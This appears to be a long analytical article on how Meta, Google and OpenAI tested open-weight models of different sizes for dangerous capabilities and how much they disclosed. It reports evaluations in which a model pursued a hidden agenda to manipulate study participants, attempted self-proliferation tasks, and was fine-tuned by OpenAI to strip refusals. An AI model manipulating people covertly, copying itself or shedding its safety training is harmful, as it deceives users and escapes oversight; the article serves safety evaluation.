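Meta did run new tests for its Llama 3.2 vision models. *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, the model card, reports "additional targeted evaluations" on CBRNE. Meta found it unlikely that image understanding increased the models' scientific capabilities compared with Llama 3.1. The card does not describe the tasks, give a score, or specify whether Meta tested the 11B, the 90B or both.

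For cyberattack, Meta extended the old results, arguing that vision is "not generally germane to cyber uplift". This argument concerns the relevance of the new feature rather than model size. It is plausible for 2024, when Meta noted in its documentation that the models could not call tools in response to a combination of text and images. A hacking agent built on them in the supported way could not have used a tool to act on a screenshot. The argument would not hold for later models that work from screenshots.

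Both arguments depend on each model being equivalent, apart from its handling of images, to an older one that Meta had tested. There is good evidence that they are equivalent. Meta built the models by attaching a separately trained vision component to Llama 3.1, and it describes them as functionally the same as the 8B and 70B when the input is only text. Their published scores also match. On MATH, the 11B and 8B both scored 51.9, and the 90B and 70B both scored 68.0.

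But this supports releasing the 90B much more than the 11B. The 90B corresponds to the 70B, which took part in the chemical and biological study and in two of the offensive cyber tests. The 11B corresponds to the 8B, which Meta left out of both, so even if adding images changed nothing, there would be no results from these tests to apply to the 11B.

### Llama 3.3: a 70B close to the old 405B

Llama 3.3, released on 6 December 2024, came in a single size, 70B. The reasoning from September would not have worked for it, because it was smaller than the 405B without being clearly less capable. It scored higher than the 405B on three of the nine benchmarks in its card:

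| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 48.0 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.5 | 92.1 | 88.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 80.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 66.4 | 68.9 | 73.3 |
| BFCL v2 (tool use) | 77.5 | 77.3 | 81.1 |

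Meta neither reported new dangerous-capability tests for Llama 3.3 nor stated that the old ones applied. In the model card's critical-risk section, Meta describes uplift testing of "the Llama 3 family of models" and a cyber study of "the Llama 3 family of LLMs", which appear to be the July studies. In the Llama 3.2 cards, Meta had attributed the cyber study to the 405B, the only model that participants used, so it broadened the wording for Llama 3.3 without adding evidence. A reader unfamiliar with the earlier cards could easily conclude that Meta had tested Llama 3.3 itself.

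Meta could have reasonably argued that its earlier test results also applied to Llama 3.3. Hugging Face lists Llama 3.1 70B as the base model of Llama 3.3, and both have a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, so much of the new model's knowledge of biology or chemistry was probably already in the model that Meta tested. The argument is weaker for hacking. Every attempt by Llama 3.1 70B to execute an exploit failed in the ransomware test, but Llama 3.3, which is the same size, scored about eight points higher on programming. Only a new test could have shown whether it would also have failed.

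### Llama 4 and the return of testing

When Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Maverick in April 2025, it had no larger finished model to rely on. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey, reports that Behemoth, the much larger "teacher" of both models, was still in training. Size had also become harder to define, because both models use only some of their parameters for each token. Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* lists 109 billion total parameters for Scout and 400 billion for Maverick, with 17 billion active at a time in each.

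Meta kept the same three critical risk areas in the Llama 4 card: CBRNE, child safety and cyberattack. It describes new evaluations of Llama 4 for CBRNE and cyberattack, and concludes that the models do not plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes. It publishes no scores for either area and does not discuss Scout and Maverick separately.

Meta disclosed far more about its Code World Model (CWM), a 32B open-weight model for programming. The technical report, *CWM* (2025), summarises the assessment, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), by Meta's preparedness and AI security teams, gives the details. The teams note that CWM competes with larger models at software engineering. Meta tested this small model directly, although in 2024 it had treated small size as a reason not to test again.

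The teams compared CWM with three public models, including Maverick. Each model had two basic tools and ten 15-minute attempts at every hacking challenge. CWM solved 10 of 40 professional-level challenges in the public Cybench set and Maverick solved 7, although Maverick has more than twelve times as many total parameters. A difference of three challenges could easily be due to chance, and Maverick did better on a multiple-choice test of cyber knowledge (70.5% against 63.6%). No model took over any of ten practice machines on Hack The Box. In chemistry and biology, the teams found that CWM performed at or below the level of the comparison models.

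From this, Meta concluded that CWM would not add meaningfully to the risk from models already in circulation. Unlike the justification Meta gave for Llama 3.2, this one requires a test of the new model, which is an advantage. But it has Meta compare the new model's risk with that of models already public, so the standard loosens each time someone releases a stronger model. The teams also did not test malicious fine-tuning, because they assumed an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models. This is a significant omission for an open-weight release. They acknowledge that safety training may explain why some models described how to solve a challenge instead of solving it, and they planned to include malicious fine-tuning in future reports.

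### Muse Glimmer: part tested, part inferred

In August 2026, Meta combined the two approaches. Muse Glimmer is a 30B model that Meta distilled from its larger Muse Spark and designed for autonomous work on home computers. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, rates it "moderate or lower risk" in three domains. The card marks the ratings for cyberattack and loss of control as "inferred" because Glimmer is "broadly weaker" than Muse Spark 1.0, which received the same ratings.

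The chemical and biological rating comes from tests of Glimmer itself. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, Glimmer scored 37.0%. Two models of similar size, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, scored 33.7% and 43.5%, and the larger open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 48.0%. Glimmer had the highest score of the three smaller models on two of the six benchmarks, including one on laboratory protocols, and Kimi K3 scored higher than Glimmer on all six. Meta also ran a suite on the obstacles that stop real attackers, but the card contains only the resulting rating.

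For the other two domains, cyberattack and loss of control, Meta makes essentially the same inference it made for Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. The label is an improvement because it shows readers which ratings Meta tested. The evidence is still thin, since the card has no scores for Muse Spark and readers can't tell from it how much weaker Glimmer is. These two domains also depend most on working autonomously, which is what Meta built Glimmer to do. Glimmer solved 76.0% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of real software repairs.

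Starting from Muse Spark poses another problem, because Meta first offered that model only through its own services. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) credits "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" with reducing catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. People who download Glimmer do not get the safeguards on Meta's servers. If Muse Spark's cyber rating depended on those safeguards, it would be weak evidence about Glimmer, and Meta does not specify in the Glimmer card whether the rating depended on them.

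### Muse Spark Open

The same question is more pressing for Muse Spark Open, Meta's newest open-weight release as of October 2026. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It is the open-weight form of Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta still keeps a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself.

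Meta said that it had given version 1.2 extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of the company's risk framework, according to Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. It could not argue that the model was small and weak. For the previous version, 1.1, Meta had been unable to rule out high risk in two domains without safeguards. Once someone removes the safety training from a downloaded copy of 1.2, its safety depends only on what the model is capable of. PyTorch announced software support for fine-tuning the model on the day Meta released it.

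## What did Google test on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and at which sizes?

Google tested the largest Gemma 2 model, the 27B, for hacking, self-proliferation and persuasion, and published scores for it but not for the 2B or 9B. For Gemma 3, released less than nine months later, Google disclosed only one dangerous-capability test, of CBRN knowledge. It reported that the models' knowledge was "low", but gave no score and didn't state which sizes it tested. The report and model card for Gemma 4, from 2026, contain no dangerous-capability results. Google has disclosed less with each generation of Gemma, while the models have become far more capable. Meta, by contrast, resumed testing its open models in 2025.

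### The tests of Gemma 2 27B

*Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024), the technical report on the family, describes the tests, which come from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* by Phuong and colleagues. The report also gives scores for Google's closed Gemini models, so readers can compare the two families. Google trained the 27B model from scratch and distilled the 2B and 9B from a larger model.

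| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking: InterCode-CTF | 34 of 76 solved | 62 of 76 |
| Hacking: Google's own challenges | 1 of 13 solved | 4 of 13 |
| Hacking: Hack The Box | 0 of 13 solved | 0 of 13 |
| Spotting vulnerable code, five datasets | 50% to 72% correct | 51% to 67% |
| Self-proliferation: whole tasks | 0 of 10 passed | 0 of 10 |
| Self-proliferation: intermediate steps | 22 of 45 passed | 25 of 45 |
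| Persuading someone to click a suspicious link | 34% of participants | 36% |
| Persuading someone to find an email address | 9% of participants | 12% |
| Persuading someone to run obfuscated code | 11% of participants | 17% |

#### A hacking challenge

InterCode-CTF is a public set of capture-the-flag challenges. In each, the model attacks a simulated server by issuing commands one at a time, reading each output before choosing the next command. It passes only if it finds the flag. For security reasons, Google excluded the challenges that require internet access, leaving 76. It warns that its scores are therefore not comparable with other published scores.

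The 27B solved 45% of the 76 challenges. CodeGemma 7B, an older Google model for programming, solved 12 (16%), and a gap that wide would rarely occur by chance. The 27B also solved six more than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

On the harder sets, the 27B solved one of Google's 13 in-house challenges and none of the 13 from Hack The Box. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each Hack The Box challenge would still fail all 13 about one time in 18, so the result does not rule out some ability. Google also does not describe any attempt to fine-tune the 27B for hacking, though anyone with the weights could do so.

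The CodeGemma result shows that Google had run these tests on a small model. It is weak evidence of how Gemma 2 9B would have scored, because CodeGemma belongs to an earlier generation and specialises in code.

#### A self-proliferation task

Self-proliferation is a model's ability to set up copies of an AI agent on other machines and acquire the resources to keep them running. In one of Google's ten tasks, the model has to install an open-source language model on a cloud server. Google scored the tasks in three ways:

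1. It checked whether the model finished the whole task unaided.
2. It divided the ten tasks into 45 milestones and tested the model on each. For the server task, the milestones might be logging in, downloading the weights and starting the new model.
3. It measured how much help an expert would have to give for the model to finish, in bits of information. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no choice, so pointing out the right one of eight options would take three bits.

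The 27B finished none of the ten tasks, not even the easiest, installing a Bitcoin wallet. It passed 22 milestones, including all of those for one task, so it could do each step of that task separately but not the whole task. To finish all ten, it would have needed 12,462 bits of help, 4% less than Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 13% more than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

#### Persuasion

Google recruited people through Prolific, a site for online studies. In the "hidden agenda" test, participants thought they were chatting with a bot that would help them learn something new, while the model had a secret goal, such as getting them to click a suspicious link. About a third clicked the link. Google suspects people were more trusting than usual because they were in a study.

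In another study, 100 people chatted with the model while role-playing as old friends. Afterwards, 80% felt a personal connection and 75% would have liked to speak to it again. The 27B model was much less effective at getting people to donate money or change their beliefs. Participants who talked to it agreed to give an average of £3.72 of a £20 bonus to charity, compared with £2.61 for those who didn't talk to a chatbot, but the difference was not significant. When it argued for the wrong answer to a factual question, participants' beliefs barely changed, while human persuaders shifted beliefs by 23 percentage points.

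These studies also give a reason to test smaller models directly. Gemini 1.0 Pro persuaded 43% of participants to click the link, while the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra persuaded only 18%, though Ultra did better on the other two requests. Testing only Ultra would have underestimated Pro's ability to get people to click the link, much as Meta's phishing test would have underestimated a smaller model if Meta had run it only on the 405B.

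### The CBRN result for Gemma 2

Google tested weapons knowledge with multiple-choice questions. It used an internal set on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and questions by Macknight and colleagues on chemical hazards. These cover more kinds of weapon than Meta's uplift study, but they test only whether the model can answer correctly, not whether it helps a person.

Google reports only that the evaluation "suggests that Gemma models' knowledge in these domains is low". It gives no score, number of questions or model size. The 27B is the most likely candidate, because Google names it in the other dangerous-capability tests, but "Gemma models" could also mean all three sizes.

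A low score on such a test can be good evidence of safety, but readers cannot tell what Google counts as low. If the questions had four options, guessing would score about 25%, and "low" could mean 30% or 50%. Google tested instruction-tuned models, which it had trained to avoid dangerous content. It does not explain how it scored any refusals, so a model that declined to answer could have been scored as if it did not know the answer.

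### One model card for three sizes

Google's *Model Page* (2024) is a single card covering all three sizes of Gemma 2. Its tables for toxicity and social bias have a column for each size, but its table of dangerous capabilities has only one column, labelled 27B. Google does not explain in the card why the 2B and 9B are missing from that table, or whether the 27B results apply to them.

The Hugging Face page for the 2B also carries a card for the whole family, Google's *Gemma 2 model card*.

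The technical report, *Gemma 2*, comes a little closer to an explanation. Google writes that it ran the 27B on hacking challenges to evaluate "Gemma models' capabilities", which implies that the 27B stands in for the family. Google could have supported this with the ordinary benchmarks in the card. On HumanEval, a programming test, the pre-trained 2B scored 17.7, the 9B 40.2 and the 27B 51.8. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, they scored 51.3, 71.3 and 75.2. These scores are good evidence that the 2B is much weaker than the 27B. It is less clear that the 9B is much weaker, particularly on tests that depend on knowledge.

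The card also differs from the report in several places:

- **Self-proliferation.** The card gives the 27B's result as 1 of 10 challenges. According to the report, the 27B passed none from start to finish, and passed every milestone of one. The card seems to use the milestone figure, which makes the model look more capable than it was.
- **False beliefs.** The card lists a 1% shift "towards incorrect belief". In the report, the figure for human persuaders is negative (−23%), although they were the ones who succeeded in misleading people. Gemma's positive 1% therefore seems to be a tiny shift towards the truth. With a margin of error of 4 points, it amounts to no effect.
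- **CBRN.** The card lists CBRN among the tests for "large-scale harm" and states that the results were within acceptable thresholds for Google's internal policies. It does not give the thresholds or repeat the finding that knowledge was low.
- **Vulnerable code.** The card leaves out this test altogether. In the report, Google describes the 27B's performance on most of the datasets as close to chance.

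### Why Google tested less on Gemma 3

Google released Gemma 3 on 12 March 2025 in four sizes (1B, 4B, 12B and 27B). The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) describes only one dangerous-capability test, which covers CBRN knowledge. It doesn't include the tests of hacking, spotting vulnerable code, self-proliferation and persuasion that were reported for Gemma 2.

Google says it chose a "streamlined" set of tests because a thorough test of a stronger model "often provides sufficient assurance" about weaker ones, a heuristic it follows. It reserved in-depth tests for models that might pose a heightened risk, but made an exception for CBRN because Gemma 3 had improved on science and mathematics tasks. The launch announcement, *Introducing Gemma 3* (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025), gives the same explanation and adds that Google matches the intensity of testing to a model's capabilities.

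Google explains more here than it did for Gemma 2. The heuristic is reasonable, and Google allows for exceptions by writing "often". But readers can't apply it without knowing which more capable model Google tested and what Google found, and the report includes neither.

#### Which more capable model?

It could not have been Gemma 2 27B, because Gemma 3 27B scored higher on all nine benchmarks that the report gives for both.

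Gemini 1.5 Pro is a possibility, since Google had published its scores on the same hacking and self-proliferation tests. But Google describes Gemma 3 27B as comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemma 3 27B scored higher on MATH (89.0 against 86.5) and much lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (42.4 against 59.1). Gemini 1.5 Pro's hacking results would also offer limited reassurance. It solved 62 of the 76 InterCode challenges and Gemma 2 27B solved 34, so Gemma 3 27B could be a much better hacker than Gemma 2 27B without being better than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

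Gemini 2.0 Pro fits the heuristic better because it beat Gemma 3 27B on every benchmark in the report's comparison, but Google cites no dangerous-capability test of it in the safety section. As with Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer, a closed model's result may also depend on safeguards that an open model lacks.

Meta's reasoning for Llama 3.2 was thin, but Meta named the model whose tests it relied on, while Google stated only a general rule. Under that rule, a test of the 27B Gemma 3 model could also cover the other three sizes (1B, 4B and 12B), but Google published no dangerous-capability result identified as coming from the 27B.

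#### Why only CBRN?

Google ran the CBRN test because Gemma 3 had become better at related tasks. It had also become better at programming. Between Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B, the score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench rose 46%, from 20.4 to 29.7, and the score on GPQA Diamond rose 24%, from 34.3 to 42.4. The family also gained support for longer inputs and for function calling, which lets a model operate software. Farabet and Warkentin promote function calling as a way to automate tasks and build agents, and the hacking and self-proliferation tests evaluate agents that operate software.

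Google may have run a new test on Gemma 3 for weapons but not for hacking because it judged weapons to be the more serious risk. That would be a sensible reason, but Google does not give it. Benchmark scores could justify skipping the hacking test, since Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had already tested for hacking, still scored higher than Gemma 3 on LiveCodeBench, at 34.2. But Gemma 3 was even further behind Gemini 1.5 Pro in science than in programming, and Google ran a new test there. Only in mathematics had Gemma 3 overtaken Gemini 1.5 Pro, so that older tests no longer gave an upper limit on its ability.

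#### The argument from other open models

In both reports, Google also predicts that the release will have a "negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" because larger and more powerful open models are already available. If that is right, it hardly matters how dangerous any of the sizes is, including the 9B and 12B, because an attacker could download a more powerful model.

The argument was stronger for Gemma 2 than for Gemma 3. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* includes a ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Gemma 3 27B scored 1338, and the only open model above it was DeepSeek-R1, with 1363. Llama 3.1 405B scored 1269. The ranking does not measure skill at hacking or biology, so the larger models may still have been more dangerous. But Google does not name the models it has in mind or compare Gemma with them on any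 dangerous task. Meta made a similar argument for its Code World Model later that year and did run the comparison.

In both reports, Google also says it had received no reports of malicious use of Gemma. This is weak evidence, because people can run the models on their own computers, where Google cannot see what they do.

### The CBRN result for Gemma 3

For Gemma 3, Google describes the same kinds of multiple-choice questions as for Gemma 2 and reaches the same conclusion, that the knowledge of "Gemma 3 models" is low. It again gives no score and does not name a size. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the models' knowledge of weapons rose between the two generations, as their scores on general science questions did, or whether it was higher in the 27B than in the 1B.

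Not knowing which size Google tested matters because the four models differ widely in capability. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score about 25, the 1B scored 19.2, the 4B 30.8, the 12B 40.9 and the 27B 42.4. If Google tested only the 27B, its conclusion would almost certainly hold for the 1B, but a test of only one of the small models would be little evidence about the 27B. The 4B is also capable enough to matter, since Google describes it as competitive with Gemma 2 27B.

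In the launch announcement, Farabet and Warkentin write that the tests of Gemma 3's potential for misuse in creating harmful substances "indicate a low risk level". The report supports a narrower claim, about what the model knows. Risk also depends on whether a model can help someone plan, solve practical problems or interpret what they see. The 4B, 12B and 27B models accept images, but Google describes no CBRN test that used images. Meta had run such tests for Llama 3.2 but did not publish the scores.

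### Content-safety tests across all sizes

The Gemma 3 model card has no CBRN results and no equivalent of the Gemma 2 card's section on dangerous capabilities. It covers child safety, content safety and "representational harms", such as stereotyping. Google found few policy violations "across all model sizes".

According to the technical report, Google sent the models a large number of adversarial requests, and human raters judged whether the answers broke Google's policies. A model that knows how to make a nerve agent but declines to explain it would pass, so the test does not show what dangerous capabilities each size has. Google says it tested without safety filters "to evaluate the model capabilities and behaviors", which makes the results easy to misread as a measure of capability, but turning off the filters does not remove the refusals that Google trained into the model.

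Google tested more than one size, but the tests covered behaviour that a user can undo by fine-tuning. According to the card, the prompts were only in English, although Gemma 3 supports over 140 languages.

According to the card, a group separate from the development team runs the "assurance evaluations" and reports the results to Google's Responsibility & Safety Council as part of the release review. So people inside the company see more than the public does, but outsiders cannot tell how much more, or for which sizes.

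### Smaller and compressed versions of Gemma 3

Google later added a much smaller model, Gemma 3 270M, to the card that covers the other four. The card gives separate benchmark scores for the 270M but no separate safety results. There is little reason to worry about this model, which scored 28.2 on ARC-c, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, barely better than guessing. Google could have convincingly extended the larger models' results to the 270M by explaining this in a sentence, but it did not. The explanation would have reached many people, since Hugging Face has shown about 1.4 million downloads of the 270M in a month.

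Quantization makes the relatively capable 27B model easier to run. At 4-bit precision, its weights take up about 15 gigabytes instead of 54. The card for one of the quantized releases repeats the main card's safety text and reports the original models' benchmark scores. Google states there that the quantized model is similar in quality to the original.

Google made the compressed versions by fine-tuning each model for about 5,000 steps to reproduce the outputs of the uncompressed one, so a large gain in dangerous capability is very unlikely. Any result for the original 27B should therefore apply to the compressed 27B too, but Google has not published a result that names the original 27B.

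The safety section of the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions Gemma 3n, a pair of models for phones released after Gemma 3, only in reporting that Gemma 4 did better than Gemma 3 and 3n on content safety. It includes no dangerous-capability result for 3n.

### Gemma 4

Google released Gemma 4 in four sizes on 2 April 2026 (The Next Web, *Google launches Gemma 4*, 2026). In June it added a 12B model, which *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents as a model for laptops. The family runs from the E2B, with 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, to the 31B. Google DeepMind was still building on the family in December 2026, and *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a version that predicts how cells respond to drugs.

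Google writes in the technical report that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, contains nearly the same sentence. Both list categories of harmful content, such as hate speech and harassment, and report few violations across all sizes. Neither gives results for CBRN, hacking or self-proliferation, or mentions the earlier tests of Gemma 2 and 3.

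Google's comparison of Gemma 4 with Gemini is hard to interpret. Google DeepMind tests its leading Gemini models for capabilities in weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. If it ran the same tests on Gemma 4, it has not published the results. But "safety evaluations" may refer only to the content tests, which would make the claim much narrower than it sounds. Google also writes in the report that its testing upholds the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework, but does not specify which tests it ran to meet them. On the product page, *Gemma 4*, Google DeepMind writes that the models undergo the same "infrastructure security protocols" as Google's proprietary models. That seems to be about protecting systems and gives no information about what the models can do.

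Meanwhile, the largest model in the family has improved a great deal:

| | Gemma 2 27B (2024) | Gemma 3 27B (2025) | Gemma 4 31B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 34.3 | 42.4 | 84.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 56.9 | 67.5 | 85.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.4 | 29.7 | 80.0 |
| Dangerous capabilities with published scores | Hacking, self-proliferation, persuasion | None | None |
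| Dangerous capabilities with a verdict only | CBRN knowledge | CBRN knowledge | None |

The LiveCodeBench scores come from more than one version of the test, but this makes little difference, because Gemma 3 27B scored 29.1 on the version Google used for Gemma 4. Gemma 4 also had the advantage of a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering.

Even the smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, outperformed Gemma 2 27B on all three benchmarks, scoring 43.4, 60.0 and 44.0. Google's hacking and self-proliferation scores for Gemma 2 27B therefore cannot be treated as upper limits for any size of Gemma 4. By Google's heuristic, assurance about Gemma 4 would have to come from a test of Gemma 4 31B or a Gemini model, and Google cites neither.

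It is also unclear which of the smaller sizes is the most capable. The 26B uses only 3.8 billion of its parameters at a time, while the 12B uses all of them. The 26B did better than the 12B on science and programming but worse on Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests work at a computer's command line. On that test, the 31B scored 36.0, the 12B 18.0, the 26B 14.0 and the E2B 3.0. Hacking and self-proliferation both depend on command-line work, so ranking these models by total size could give the wrong order for those two risks.

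The table below shows how Google's documents describe testing at each size. "Rule only" means Google cited its general rule of thumb about more capable models but did not name the model it relied on.

| Model | CBRN knowledge | Cyberattack | Self-proliferation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Covered only by implication; verdict without a score | Covered only by implication; scores are for the 27B | Covered only by implication; scores are for the 27B | Covered only by implication; scores are for the 27B |
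| Gemma 2 27B | Covered only by implication; verdict without a score | Tested, with results reported | Tested, with results reported | Tested, with results reported |
| Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Covered only by implication; verdict without a score | Rule only | Rule only | Rule only |
| Gemma 3 27B, quantized | Covered only by implication; no new result | Rule only | Rule only | Rule only |
| Gemma 3 270M | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
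| Gemma 4 E2B, E4B, 12B, 26B and 31B | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

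## What did OpenAI test on gpt-oss-120b, and what does it say about gpt-oss-20b?

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b's ability to help with biological weapons, hack, and do AI research. It then fine-tuned the model for biology and for hacking, as a well-funded attacker might, and tested it again. It released gpt-oss-20b on the same day in August 2025 but reported no findings on biology or hacking for that model. It also didn't say, as Meta had for Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, that the larger model's results apply to the smaller one. The closest it came to a justification was describing the 120b as the "more capable" of the two in the companion paper.

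| Release | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Tested, with results reported, before and after malicious fine-tuning | Tested, with results reported, before and after malicious fine-tuning | Tested, with results reported; no malicious fine-tuning |
| gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Covered only by implication |
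| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and 20b (October 2025) | Stated extension from the gpt-oss study | Stated extension from the gpt-oss study | Not mentioned |
| Privacy Filter, 1.5B (April 2026) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### Which model each part of the card names

In the model card, OpenAI reports on both sizes until it reaches severe risks:

| Part of the card | Models named |
|---|---|
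| Ordinary benchmarks, including health and languages | 120b and 20b |
| Refusal of disallowed requests | 120b and 20b |
| Jailbreaks and conflicting instructions | 120b and 20b |
| Hallucination and social bias | 120b and 20b |
| Finding that the model is below the policy's thresholds | 120b |
| Malicious fine-tuning for biology and hacking | 120b |
| Comparison with other open models on biology | 120b |
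| Outside testing by SecureBio | 120b |
| AI self-improvement results | "The gpt-oss models" |

The 20b refuses a little less reliably than the 120b. On the harder of two refusal tests, the 120b avoided giving unsafe answers to 81.7% of requests about violent wrongdoing, compared with 74.4% for the 20b, although the 20b did better in three of the eleven categories. Its jailbreak scores were within two points of the 120b's. The 20b did much worse when a user tried to trick it into printing a phrase the developer had forbidden, resisting 66.1% of the time compared with 90.9% for the 120b.

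The hallucination test also gives some indication of how much knowledge each model has. Without internet access, gpt-oss-120b correctly answered 16.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7%. OpenAI attributes such results to smaller models having less knowledge of the world.

OpenAI reports the severe-risk results under its Preparedness Framework, which tracks three categories (biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement) and sets a "High" threshold in each. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices enough help to create a known biological threat. It reaches High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would.

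OpenAI writes that it ran these evaluations on gpt-oss-120b and that the model, as released, reached none of the three thresholds. Just before the refusal results, OpenAI also states that the results in the card describe both models "except where otherwise noted", which, taken literally, could include the severe-risk tests. But OpenAI names only the 120b each time it describes what it ran for the thresholds, and its written findings on biology and hacking never mention the 20b. These specific descriptions are better evidence of which model was tested than the general statement is.

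### The simulated attacker

Wallace, Watkins and three colleagues at OpenAI describe the fine-tuning study in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They criticise earlier open releases, including Llama 3, for estimating harm from how often the released model refuses, even though an attacker can change the model. This is a little unfair to Meta, which also ran an uplift study and several hacking tests. But Meta did not train Llama 3 to be better at any harmful task and then measure the result.

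OpenAI assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect relevant data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. This attacker could not build a model of similar quality from scratch but could do a lot of further training on one. OpenAI simulated the attacker using its own training methods. It trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, and trained others both to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

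After OpenAI removed gpt-oss-120b's refusals, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Training it for capability then helped substantially in biology but hardly at all in hacking. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached High in either category.

It is uncertain how close this came to the true worst case. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their tools were simple, and that further pre-training might add dangerous knowledge that fine-tuning does not. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data, but the filter may have had little effect. OpenAI's closed model o4-mini, trained without the same reduction in biology data, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests after both had the same anti-refusal training.

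The researchers tested a near-final version of the 120b, while the card reports on the released one, so the figures in the two documents do not match exactly. They disclose this in a footnote and add that the two versions have similar capabilities. This gives a reason for the small step of applying their results to the released 120b, but the paper offers no similar reason for applying them to the 20b.

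### Biology

OpenAI ran five biology tests and compared most of the scores with those of people who hold doctorates in relevant fields.

| Test | Task | Human score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers on the five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Released 120b near 0% because it refused; fine-tuned 120b above the experts |
| Virology troubleshooting | Working out why a laboratory experiment failed | 40% (average) | All models above |
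| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Correcting an error in a published laboratory procedure | 54%, and 42% for the median expert | All models below both |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things people usually learn by doing | 80% (experts' most common answers), 63% (80th-percentile expert) | All models between the two |
| TroubleshootingBench | Correcting an error in an unpublished laboratory procedure | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | All models below |

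The released gpt-oss-120b scored near zero on the long-form biology questions only because it refused to answer them. Once OpenAI removed the refusals, the model could put together information on every stage, from the initial idea to release of the agent. OpenAI published refusal results for gpt-oss-20b, but no biology result identified as coming from a version of it without refusals.

The 120b's weakness was debugging laboratory procedures. It stayed below the experts on both written-answer tests of that skill, even after OpenAI trained it specifically to improve. OpenAI gives this in the card as its main reason for placing the model below High, and adds that the model's inability to read images limits its use for laboratory work that depends on seeing things.

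The human scores used in these comparisons are rough. OpenAI calls the 54% on ProtocolQA a consensus score in the card but the 80th-percentile expert's score in the paper. Nineteen scientists supplied the human scores for that test and twelve for TroubleshootingBench. The virology questions originally included photographs, so OpenAI also ran text-only versions.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested the 120b separately. According to the paper, the fine-tuned versions averaged about the same as OpenAI's closed model o3 on four of SecureBio's automated tests. They scored about 3 to 5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 when DeepSeek could browse the web. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks, agent tasks and manual probing. Overall, it judged the fine-tuned 120b to be below o3 in reliability and depth.

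The comparison with o3 is useful because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. The margin is not comfortable, though, because in July 2025, weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI began treating another of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

### Was the 120b more dangerous than other open models?

OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what anyone could already download. It compared the 120b's biology scores with those of three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The last two came out during the study.

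No model led on every test. The fine-tuned 120b was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and within the margin of error of all three comparison models on the long-form questions. On TroubleshootingBench, both the original and the fine-tuned 120b beat all three by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do.

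The comparison favored the 120b, which makes this conclusion safer. According to OpenAI's current web version of the card, OpenAI gave the 120b a web browser and extra training but tested the rivals without either, using jailbreak prompts when the rivals refused. With equal treatment, the rivals would probably have scored higher, narrowing the 120b's lead. OpenAI tried to account for this by also testing Perplexity's Deep Research, which is apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

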